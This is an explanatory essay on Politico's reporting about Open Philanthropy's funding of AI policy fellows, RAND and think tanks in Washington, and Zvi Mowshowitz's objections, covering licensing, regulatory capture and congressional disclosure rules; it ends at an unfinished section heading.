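# Zvi Mowshowitz's Reply to Politico on Open Philanthropy and AI Policy Staff in Washington

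## What did Politico report about Open Philanthropy and AI policy?

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published a series of articles about the influence of the foundation Open Philanthropy on American artificial intelligence policy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon reported that the foundation was paying for AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, largely through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that the money was shifting lawmakers' attention from present dangers to remote ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, objected to how the articles treated funding, disclosure and motive.

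Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement started at Oxford University and first favoured projects such as handing out mosquito nets, which save lives cheaply. Part of it has since focused on preventing catastrophes, and particularly on reducing existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. By autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

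Congress wanted to act on AI that autumn but had not decided how. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was holding closed "AI Insight Forums" with three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. At the first forum, on 13 September, he asked the technology executives and civil rights advocates present whether government had a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. They disagreed about licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop or release the most advanced systems, as Roll Call reported in *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Five days before the forum, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had announced a bipartisan framework for legislation. Inside Privacy (2023) listed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body first among the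 framework's goals. Because no bill was settled, the people advising these few offices might have real influence on the result.

Such offices employ few people who understand the technology. One remedy is to host a fellow, who works in a congressional office, agency or think tank while an outside organisation pays the salary. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science already ran fellowship programmes when Open Philanthropy invited applications for its own in 2021, from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Fellows would train for some weeks, look for a host with the programme's help, and then work there full-time, in most cases for a year with a possible second. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the foundation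 incubated it because he had no nonprofit of his own, and that he had always planned to make it independent. The programme became Horizon. Most of its fellows earn a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot says the fellow and the host decide together what the fellow works on.

### The story of 13 October 2023

Politico ran Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) exactly a month after Schumer's first forum. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the staff of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks including the RAND Corporation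 and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Bordelon's figure of "nearly $3 million" matches Open Philanthropy's records, which list $2,869,940 for the first cohort, in 2022. The records also list fifteen fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, one in Heinrich's office and the other with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Rounds, Young and Blumenthal are not on the list and took on their fellows later. "AI fellows" is also a loose name for the programme as a whole. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one fellow had helped run the health department's scheme for free COVID tests and masks.

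The fellows' work inside the Senate is much less certain. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He based this on Open Philanthropy's general job description, which lists "drafting legislation" among the tasks of any congressional fellow, and on photographs showing two fellows at the September forum. But Young's spokesperson said that the senator's biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee, which had since hired its fellow full-time, said that the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not answer. These replies are weak evidence, because offices have good reason to play down outside help, but Bordelon did not identify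 any clause of a bill that a fellow had written.

Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to think tanks. RAND, an old and well-connected policy institute, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and, by Bordelon's figures, $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, could spend both gifts at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the April money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. If anything, Bordelon's total for RAND was low, since Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for biosecurity, not $10 million, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month the story ran.

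CSET, whose founding director was Matheny, depended far more heavily on the foundation. It opened in January 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms. Bordelon reported another $42 million in 2021. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives the same figure, though Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $38.92 million. The Hoya puts CSET's total funding at just over $100 million, so Bordelon's description of a think tank living "almost entirely" on Open Philanthropy's money is fair. A CSET spokesperson told him that the centre keeps complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

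An email comes closest to showing influence over a particular policy. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, wrote to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers of both parties. He said the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

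Bordelon pointed out that Alstott sent this email in the same month as the $5.5 million gift. The timing alone proves little. Hiday denied that the money had any bearing on RAND's recommendations, and others also backed licensing, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the email shows that a researcher at an institute that received Open Philanthropy funding presented a specific, far-reaching rule to congressional staff almost five months before Blumenthal and Hawley announced theirs. Bordelon did not establish whether the senators drew on it.

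The grants, the placements and the email establish a good deal of access, but not a takeover of Washington. Politico's headline presented that access as control, and the line beneath it described a network "pushing policymakers to put AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda". Others went further, including Lazzaro (2023), who told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter four days later that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had mostly left that charge of secrecy to the people he quoted.

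### Existential risk and present harms

The critics Bordelon named worried most about the network's agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended the September forum, called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". AI systems already in use introduce bias, spread misinformation, weaken privacy and threaten copyright, and she feared that lawmakers preoccupied with extinction would write "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Both also expected licensing to favour the biggest AI firms, some of which have ties to the foundation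 and its funders.

Hiday, speaking for RAND, replied that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks" at the same time as other effects of the technology. This is plainly true of research, since one institute can pay for both. Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which he thinks gives a technology issue one burst of attention and then moves on. He asked, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" The two sides therefore differ over whether lawmakers have a fixed amount of attention, and one could at least look for evidence of that.

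The Senate's calendar gives the critics only weak support. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) followed all nine of Schumer's forums, and only the eighth, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer's other topics included the workforce, copyright, privacy and liability, and thirteen of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums came from labour unions. He opened the eighth by asking each of the seventeen participants for a "p(doom)", a personal probability of catastrophe from AI, which suggests that the idea had spread. But one participant, Okezue Bell of the youth organisation Fidutam, reported hearing many arguments there that working on near-term harms is a way to prevent long-term ones. If that is right, a single law might serve both camps. However, the critics' prediction was about what Congress would eventually pass, and a list of meetings cannot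 settle that.

### From the executive order to the lobbyists

On 3 December Bordelon reported on congressional fellows funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft. On 16 December he reported again on RAND, this time on its role in the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. In a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, restated the article's main findings that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

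Cruz's letter is partisan and largely about what he calls censorship, and a match between testimony and the order does not show who wrote which part. Still, RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order. It was one of several advisers. Biden had put his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in charge of AI strategy, and Reed was also meeting people such as the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*.

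Two days after the RAND story, Bordelon explained his thinking to a colleague in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). He acknowledged that former White House officials at a think tank often stay close to the White House, but he was troubled by their connection to "an ideological movement" with links to the leading AI companies. He said that Open Philanthropy's grants often come with few conditions beyond a subject area, but that the money still made sceptics in Washington unwilling to criticise it on the record. He had also obtained audio of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern.

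On this account, a funder that pays generously for research on one subject gets many papers on it without dictating their conclusions, so RAND's assurances of independence could all be true. The idea is plausible but hard to check, because the people who could confirm a chilling effect will not give their names. Bordelon then added his own view to those of the critics, saying there was "just not enough evidence" for some of the fears about the most advanced systems.

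His next story, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, appeared on 26 December. "Congress" in the headline referred to six members, the leaders from both parties of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees. They had written on 14 December to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute under Biden's order. NIST staff had told the committee that they planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The members asked for transparency and complained that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential", according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office.

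The members did not identify the two groups. Two anonymous sources told Bordelon that RAND was one, and a footnote to the letter cited a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST replied that it had made no decisions. The letter is good evidence of bipartisan unease about the quality of the research and how NIST was choosing its partners. Readers had to rely on the two anonymous sources for the claim that Open Philanthropy's money was behind that unease.

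Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (30 December 2023) dealt with culture as much as money. It described Washington's effective altruists as young, mostly white and male, often living in group houses, and more like religious converts than policy professionals. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called the movement a "cult". These descriptions have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and the reporting on lawmakers was more useful. Foushee had called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said that he was concerned about such risks too, but that AI was already sorting people's résumés. Representative Ted Lieu said that very few of the groups warning of catastrophe came to him about bias in facial recognition.

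Lieu's remark is the best evidence in the series for crowding out, though it concerns who turns up to lobby rather than what Congress decides. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Bordelon that the money for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided". Another of his comments fits poorly with the October headline. He had heard that the effective altruists "were having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge things where Washington expects modest ones.

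The same article gave the other side more space than the October article had. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of the movement, insisted that the movement's members believe what they say and that Washington can handle near-term and existential risks together. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered the complaint about evidence by saying that data on catastrophes is scarce because they have not happened yet, and that before COVID people had "derided as speculative" the foundation's work on pandemics. His argument is a good one against ignoring the risk, but it gives less support to licensing or any other particular law.

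On 23 February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year. Their backers included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a fund supported by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to require permits for "high-risk" systems, impose liability for severe harms and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Bordelon presented the lobbying as the next step after the congressional fellows and the RAND grants, and critics made the same objection as Raji had in October. Politico later reported on spending by IBM, Meta and Nvidia to lobby against strict safety rules, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter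 #35* summarised that report.

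## What did Zvi Mowshowitz object to?

Mowshowitz shares the fear that Bordelon's critics dismissed. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog sums up Mowshowitz's position as "If anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone probably dies". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Mowshowitz also founded Balsa Research, a think tank that works on American shipping, environmental review and housing, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism.

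In early November 2023, between Bordelon's October story and his December ones, Mowshowitz responded to another Politico article, a profile of Biden's adviser Bruce Reed. He was writing about Reed, not Open Philanthropy's grants or the Horizon fellows, so he did not answer Bordelon's claims one by one. But he did answer a theory of motive that some readers had already drawn from Bordelon's reporting. For example, the headline of Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) described the network's purpose as creating AI policies that favour Silicon Valley.

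### The theory of regulatory capture

Mowshowitz rejected the idea that AI regulation, and any warning of more than ordinary harm, is a "ploy by incumbents". On that theory, the leading AI companies want rules that shut out their competitors, and telling the public that their product might kill everyone is good marketing. But he thought there were two good reasons to be wary of regulation. It might strangle the industry, or it might come too early and lock in mistakes, perhaps to the benefit of the biggest firms. He said that without these worries he would want to move much faster on regulation.

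Mowshowitz objected to the claim that the officials writing the rules intend to enrich Big Tech, or that everyone involved is "either bought and paid for or fully hoodwinked". He agreed that Google and Microsoft are trying to tilt the rules, as companies always do, and that rules meant to restrain big corporations often end up helping them. His main evidence against the claim was Reed. The profile portrayed Reed as deeply worried about Big Tech, and Reed had earlier favoured proposals that Mowshowitz considered hostile to technology companies of every size. Mowshowitz thought it would be odd for the incumbents to use him to carry out such a plan. He added that his own direct experience strongly contradicted the theory.

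He was right to separate who gains from a rule from why people wrote it, but the distinction weakens Naked Capitalism's version of the charge more than that of Bordelon's named critics. Their worry that licensing would favour the largest firms is a prediction about effects, and Mowshowitz had just agreed that such effects are common. Reed was only one of the people who shaped the executive order. The RAND staff who helped with it may have acted purely out of conviction, but a White House official who distrusts Google can still take advice that happens to help Google.

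Readers have to take claims of direct experience on trust. They also have to trust Mowshowitz's remark that he was "rather confident" that Sam Altman had not arranged a limit in the order as part of a conspiracy, since he gave no reason for it.

His reading of the order is better evidence. He thought it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests but not to run any. He joked that Meta could technically comply by sending an email asking what safety tests are. Such a light requirement would do little to keep competitors out. But he also expected it to grow into a real testing requirement, which is the stage that people who fear capture have in mind.

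Mowshowitz took up the later stage when he answered an open letter about the order from the investor Marc Andreessen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and others. The letter warned that demanding proof of safety would leave AI to a handful of big companies. Mowshowitz replied "Huge if true" and argued that if a model could cause a catastrophe and only big companies could show that theirs was safe, the choice would be between letting only those companies build it and letting nobody build it. He thought there was a lot to be said for letting nobody build it, an outcome that a company hoping to profit from licensing would not want. But his argument about capture depends largely on the models being that dangerous, and someone who doubts this, as Raji does, has no reason to accept the choice he offers.

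### Whether to follow the money

A week after his comments on Reed, Mowshowitz wrote about the European Union's AI Act, as negotiators fought over whether it should regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. He complained that almost all the discussion was about which corporations were lobbying and which would profit, "instead of asking what would be good for humans". Applied to Washington, the complaint is that people can't judge whether licensing is a good idea from a grant to RAND.

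That is true, but few members of Congress can judge the technical case for themselves, so the source of advice is a reasonable clue to how far they should trust it. The source matters more when evidence is thin, as Open Philanthropy's chief executive admitted it is for catastrophes. Mowshowitz used such clues too. In the same discussion of the AI Act, he called the Big Tech companies resisting regulation "anti-bootleggers". Economists use "bootleggers" for people who support a rule because they profit from it, and "Baptists" for those who support it on principle. He also suggested that Andreessen found the order's definitions too broad because Andreessen wanted no restrictions on anyone. It is as fair to consider interests and motives when a foundation's grantees propose a rule as when industry opposes one.

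In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz argued that governments in a crisis do "very blunt things that are already on the table" rather than design careful new programmes. People who want a particular measure therefore have to develop it, and talk to those it affects, years ahead, before there is any public demand for it. He was defending Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful systems. He said that a pause proposed now will fail, but that it might be ready for use in, say, 2034.

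The same reasoning would justify paying for policy fellows or for a draft licensing law. A critic could accept all of it and become more worried, because if emergency laws are based on proposals drafted in advance, whoever pays for the drafting has a lot of influence over them. It also matters how openly people work. Pause AI campaigns in public, whereas RAND's Alstott wanted his licensing proposal kept private.

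Lazzaro also described Open Philanthropy as "tied to leading AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic". Mowshowitz is himself critical of those firms. He told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about extinction should not take jobs advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI or DeepMind, whether to gain influence or to further their careers. "Those people are doing a bad thing," he said, though he did not think they were bad people. He made an exception for genuine safety work and, more cautiously, for jobs at Anthropic if the employee was willing to quit.

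His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that other people who usually give sound advice think it is insane not to take basically any role at one of the labs. So some people who share Mowshowitz's fear of AI deliberately seek influence inside the companies, while he mostly wants nothing to do with them. His attitude is therefore weak evidence about the funders.

Mowshowitz also believes that institutions change the people who join them, often within three years. He was talking about careers, but the idea also makes it less clear that fellows act as agents of a foundation, since a year in a Senate office might change a fellow more than the fellow changes the office. The idea is less reassuring in the case of Senator Blumenthal's fellow, who came straight from OpenAI and may already have been changed by working there.

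### Science fiction and present harms

The profile of Reed called some of the risks "seemingly sci-fi." Mowshowitz found it weird to treat this as an insult when technology was advancing so fast. He has a point against Representative Foushee, who made a similar remark without giving a further reason, since plenty of real technology once sounded like fiction. Venkatasubramanian's objection is harder to dismiss because he also asked for evidence. Rapid progress is a reason to look for that evidence, but does not provide it.

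Mowshowitz also complained that people worried about harms such as algorithmic bias fight to keep attention on their own cause and treat the matter as a conflict, while people worried about extinction "dutifully continue to say 'why not both'". He thought the measures needed against extinction would soon affect the present harms too. In his view, Reed had the right attitude.

Mowshowitz found some support for "both" in opinion polls, which he read as showing that ordinary people believe in the everyday harms and the existential risks, and favour regulation aimed at each. This makes it harder to argue that a foundation invented the concern. But he admitted that these opinions were largely "instinctual and shallow" and that voters did not treat AI as a priority. Polls also provide no evidence about Venkatasubramanian's worry that Congress gets only one chance to act. Mowshowitz, however, expected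 AI to become more important to voters rapidly, which would give Congress reason to return to it.

Mowshowitz did not address the difference in resources. If funding for AI policy staff is as uneven as Hanson told Bordelon, "why not both" is easier to say from the better-funded side.

### Openness about aims

Bordelon's sources and readers complained of secrecy about money. Mowshowitz's remarks in November and in the interview were about whether people are open about what they want the government to do. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is better when people say what they believe "loudly and clearly", and that someone should sometimes be out picketing with signs. He had not joined Pause AI, and he thought most people should probably leave its strategy to others, but he strongly opposed disparaging those who ask for stronger measures. These views cannot settle whether anyone hid the source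 of the fellows' salaries.

A reader commenting on *AI #35*, one of Mowshowitz's weekly posts, raised a problem that publishing grants would not fix. The reader recalled effective altruists in AI governance saying that their more pragmatic colleagues supported strong regulation but were "just not allowed to say it" and would come out for it when the time was right. The reader had come to think that this was probably wrong, or at least oversold, and wanted the pragmatists to speak up. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, some people advising on AI policy either hid their real aims from the public or let their allies believe that they had bolder aims than they did.

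According to lukeprog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, similarly suspects that effective altruists word their warnings mildly in large part because of what one can say "in polite company". Speaking only for himself, lukeprog replied that he had held a much blunter view since 2010.

### How effective altruists reacted

Effective altruists discussing Bordelon's reporting among themselves raised some complaints that Mowshowitz had not made about the Reed profile. One accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage of the movement, and of holding criticism of effective altruism to a much lower standard than defence of it. Another noted that some people in the movement saw the series as "hit pieces", but pointed out that Bordelon was one of Politico's main reporters on Big Tech's lobbying. His later article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains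 the upper hand*, covered the companies' own campaign against strict rules.

The person who complained of bad faith also thought the funders were partly to blame, and cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore said that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose their influence with the AI companies. If she is right, Mowshowitz's case against the capture theory leaves out part of the problem. In her account, nobody is bought or deceived, and the funders sincerely fear AI, but they still avoid paying for the campaign that the companies would like least.

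## Were the fellows a conflict of interest, and was their funding hidden?

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton alleged that the fellows had a conflict of interest. He directed the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He thought Congress should keep fellows off any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests, and that they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. In Horizon's case, he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

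Stretton was combining a policy aim with a financial interest. A drug company lobbies on drug prices to make money, but a foundation that wants stricter AI laws because it fears extinction gets no richer if Congress agrees with it. Open Philanthropy certainly had a policy aim. When it invited applications in 2021, it told candidates that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities and that US policy would shape those effects. By Stretton's first test, then, any fellow it paid to work on AI in a Senate office had a conflict, regardless of anyone's shareholdings.

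Congress's own rules are narrower, or at least vaguer. The Senate bars fellows from working on subjects that touch the interests of the "individual company or industry" paying them, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, and a foundation is neither a company nor an industry. House offices should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization". The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee, which may accept her help if she stays off legislation that would directly benefit the company. It is debatable whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress passes a law the foundation believes in, and the manual has no example like that.

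POGO, an advocacy group that places its own fellows in Congress, reads the rules broadly and applies that reading to itself. It makes its fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and it talks with them only about matters such as pay and administration. Horizon could hardly have done the same while Open Philanthropy was its main backer, because its AI fellows would have had to avoid the subject they had come to work on.

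In one of POGO's own cases, the American Nuclear Society, a scientific body with members from more than 1,600 companies, universities and agencies, paid $60,000 in 2016 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee. He worked on an energy bill that came to include nuclear provisions the society had lobbied on. POGO thought this appeared to break the Senate's rules but did not accuse the society of planning it. The society's members stood to gain commercially from the bill. Open Philanthropy's case is equally serious only if the foundation or its funders stood to gain commercially from AI laws.

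### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon's October article listed many connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and a year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. RAND's Jason Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

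Moskovitz replied that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work", and that he had invested for the same reason he gave money away, to make AI safer. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee".

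These replies answer the suggestion of personal greed well. But even with Moskovitz's pledge, his philanthropy will have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and it spends some of its money on AI policy. None of the quoted replies addressed Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. This is the most ordinary kind of conflict on the list, since a company's president usually owns part of it. A senator's office would want to know about the marriage before taking advice on rules for Anthropic, even though the foundation could reasonably say that Karnofsky did not choose what a fellow in the Senate worked on.

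But Stretton goes too far in referring to the industry and "its staffers." A foundation paid the fellows' salaries, and their backgrounds varied. Open Philanthropy placed two people in Congress in 2022. One had come from the chip company Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, and the other had been a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Remco Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

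### Who gains from licensing

The financial charge depends on whether the policies the network favoured would make OpenAI and Anthropic richer. Licensing was the obvious candidate. Matheny had recommended it to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had supported with a grant in 2020, had also advocated it. Deborah Raji argued that only some companies could comply, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead put costs "specifically" on companies with vast resources, and that smaller developers would gain because their less dangerous systems would need no licence.

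An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a company needs a licence for any model that costs more than a certain amount to train, and the licence costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. The table gives that cost as a share of each company's training budget.

| Invented company | Training budget | Licence needed above $100 million | Licence needed above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
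| Large | $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Medium | $20 million | Nothing | 25% |
| Small | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Levine is right if the threshold is $100 million, because only the large company pays. At $10 million the medium company pays too, and the burden on it is ten times as heavy, as Raji feared. Even the high threshold gives the large company some protection. If the medium company tries to catch up by training a $110 million model, it needs its first licence just as it becomes a serious rival, which costs about 4.5% of its budget. A regulator could also delay or refuse the licence.

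Levine spoke of "frontier models", so he was assuming a high threshold. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had in mind limits on who could work on "risky" AI, a category that might be much wider, and he expected such limits to give today's leaders an advantage. Bordelon quoted neither man on where the threshold should be, so they may have been arguing about different laws.

The companies did not agree about licensing either. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had the closer ties to the foundation, so Clark's opposition counts against the idea that the network was doing the company's bidding. Altman's support does fit Raji's theory, but Axios' *AI+ Government* has since contrasted the broad regulation he once supported with OpenAI's later efforts to avoid regulation. This suggests OpenAI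 did not see strict rules as a lasting advantage. It may also have changed its mind because Washington's politics had changed.

### What the public could find out

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the charge about disclosure. He told Bordelon that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an apparently separate foundation.

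The charge of hidden funding is wrong for the first group of fellows. The foundation advertised the programme under its own name. In 2022, more than a year before Politico's story, it published the fellows' biographies and hosts as they were starting work, and the grant page from Open Philanthropy (2022) also names all the fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the original advertisement, is still online, with a note that the foundation no longer runs the programme. Horizon's site also listed its fellows and their backgrounds, and Bordelon used it for his story.

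Much less is on record about Horizon's funding after it became independent. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed him the next month and named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

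Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects tax data, lists $25,000 in total gifts from the Amado foundation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, about two-fifths of the roughly $30 million listed for 2022 to 2024. Most of the rest, about $17 million, came through three sponsors of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders can remain anonymous. The public cannot tell how much of Horizon's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, or who else gave a large part of it. Skaggs had a point here, though anonymous giving of this kind is legal and common.

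A senator with a Horizon fellow could satisfy the Senate's disclosure rule by naming Horizon, without naming its donors. When an outside organisation pays someone to work in the Senate, the supervising senator must report the source and amount of the pay at the start, at the end of every quarter and when the person leaves. The form for this, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), becomes a public record. It has a space for the sponsoring organisation but none for that organisation's donors. POGO found the same problem with fellows from the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies. They correctly named the institute, but nobody had to disclose that its sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute.

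Many offices did not do even that. POGO examined 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% left out the source of the money. Only 30% of the Senate fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science listed from 2008 to 2018 had filed both required forms. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit a Senate office. The House required no such reports, so a Horizon fellow on the House Science Committee did not have to tell the public who was paying. Skaggs's example of a lobbying group with a separate foundation is therefore a fair criticism of Congress, which allowed that arrangement.

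Fellows' own investments can stay private too. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) requires financial disclosure from fellows who earned at least $132,552 that year, well above the base salary of most Horizon fellows.

### Whether Horizon chose believers

Zwetsloot answered the charge of conflict by saying that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, that its fellows held varied views on them, and that it did not direct anyone to a particular office. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon was a separate organisation, when the consultants who later founded it did that work.

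Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, that is somewhat at odds with this. It invited people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that "ideological diversity" was valued and that no particular worldview was expected. By the time of Bordelon's story, the wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

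Open Philanthropy was blunter in its call for the first group, a 2021 post on a discussion forum for effective altruists. It listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among the things selectors would mainly look for. Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future. The post also described the fellowship as a way to enlarge the community working on US policy and the foundation's longtermist causes. A placement could be renewed for a second term only if the foundation, the host and the fellow all agreed.

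That seems to be a form of screening. Zwetsloot may have been right about Horizon in 2023, and people can share an interest in catastrophic risk without thinking a catastrophe is likely. The first fellows do not seem to have been chosen for one opinion. One had organised with Data for Black Lives, which later helped convene a Capitol Hill briefing on the harms of existing AI. Another had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. But the foundation did ask for people who cared about its subjects, and the later denials would have been more convincing if they had acknowledged this.

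By 2026 Horizon was telling applicants that fellows decide which hosts to approach and that the host fully supervises and directs their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). This limits what a funder can order a fellow to do, but does not affect who gets into the programme.

### How other fellowships compare

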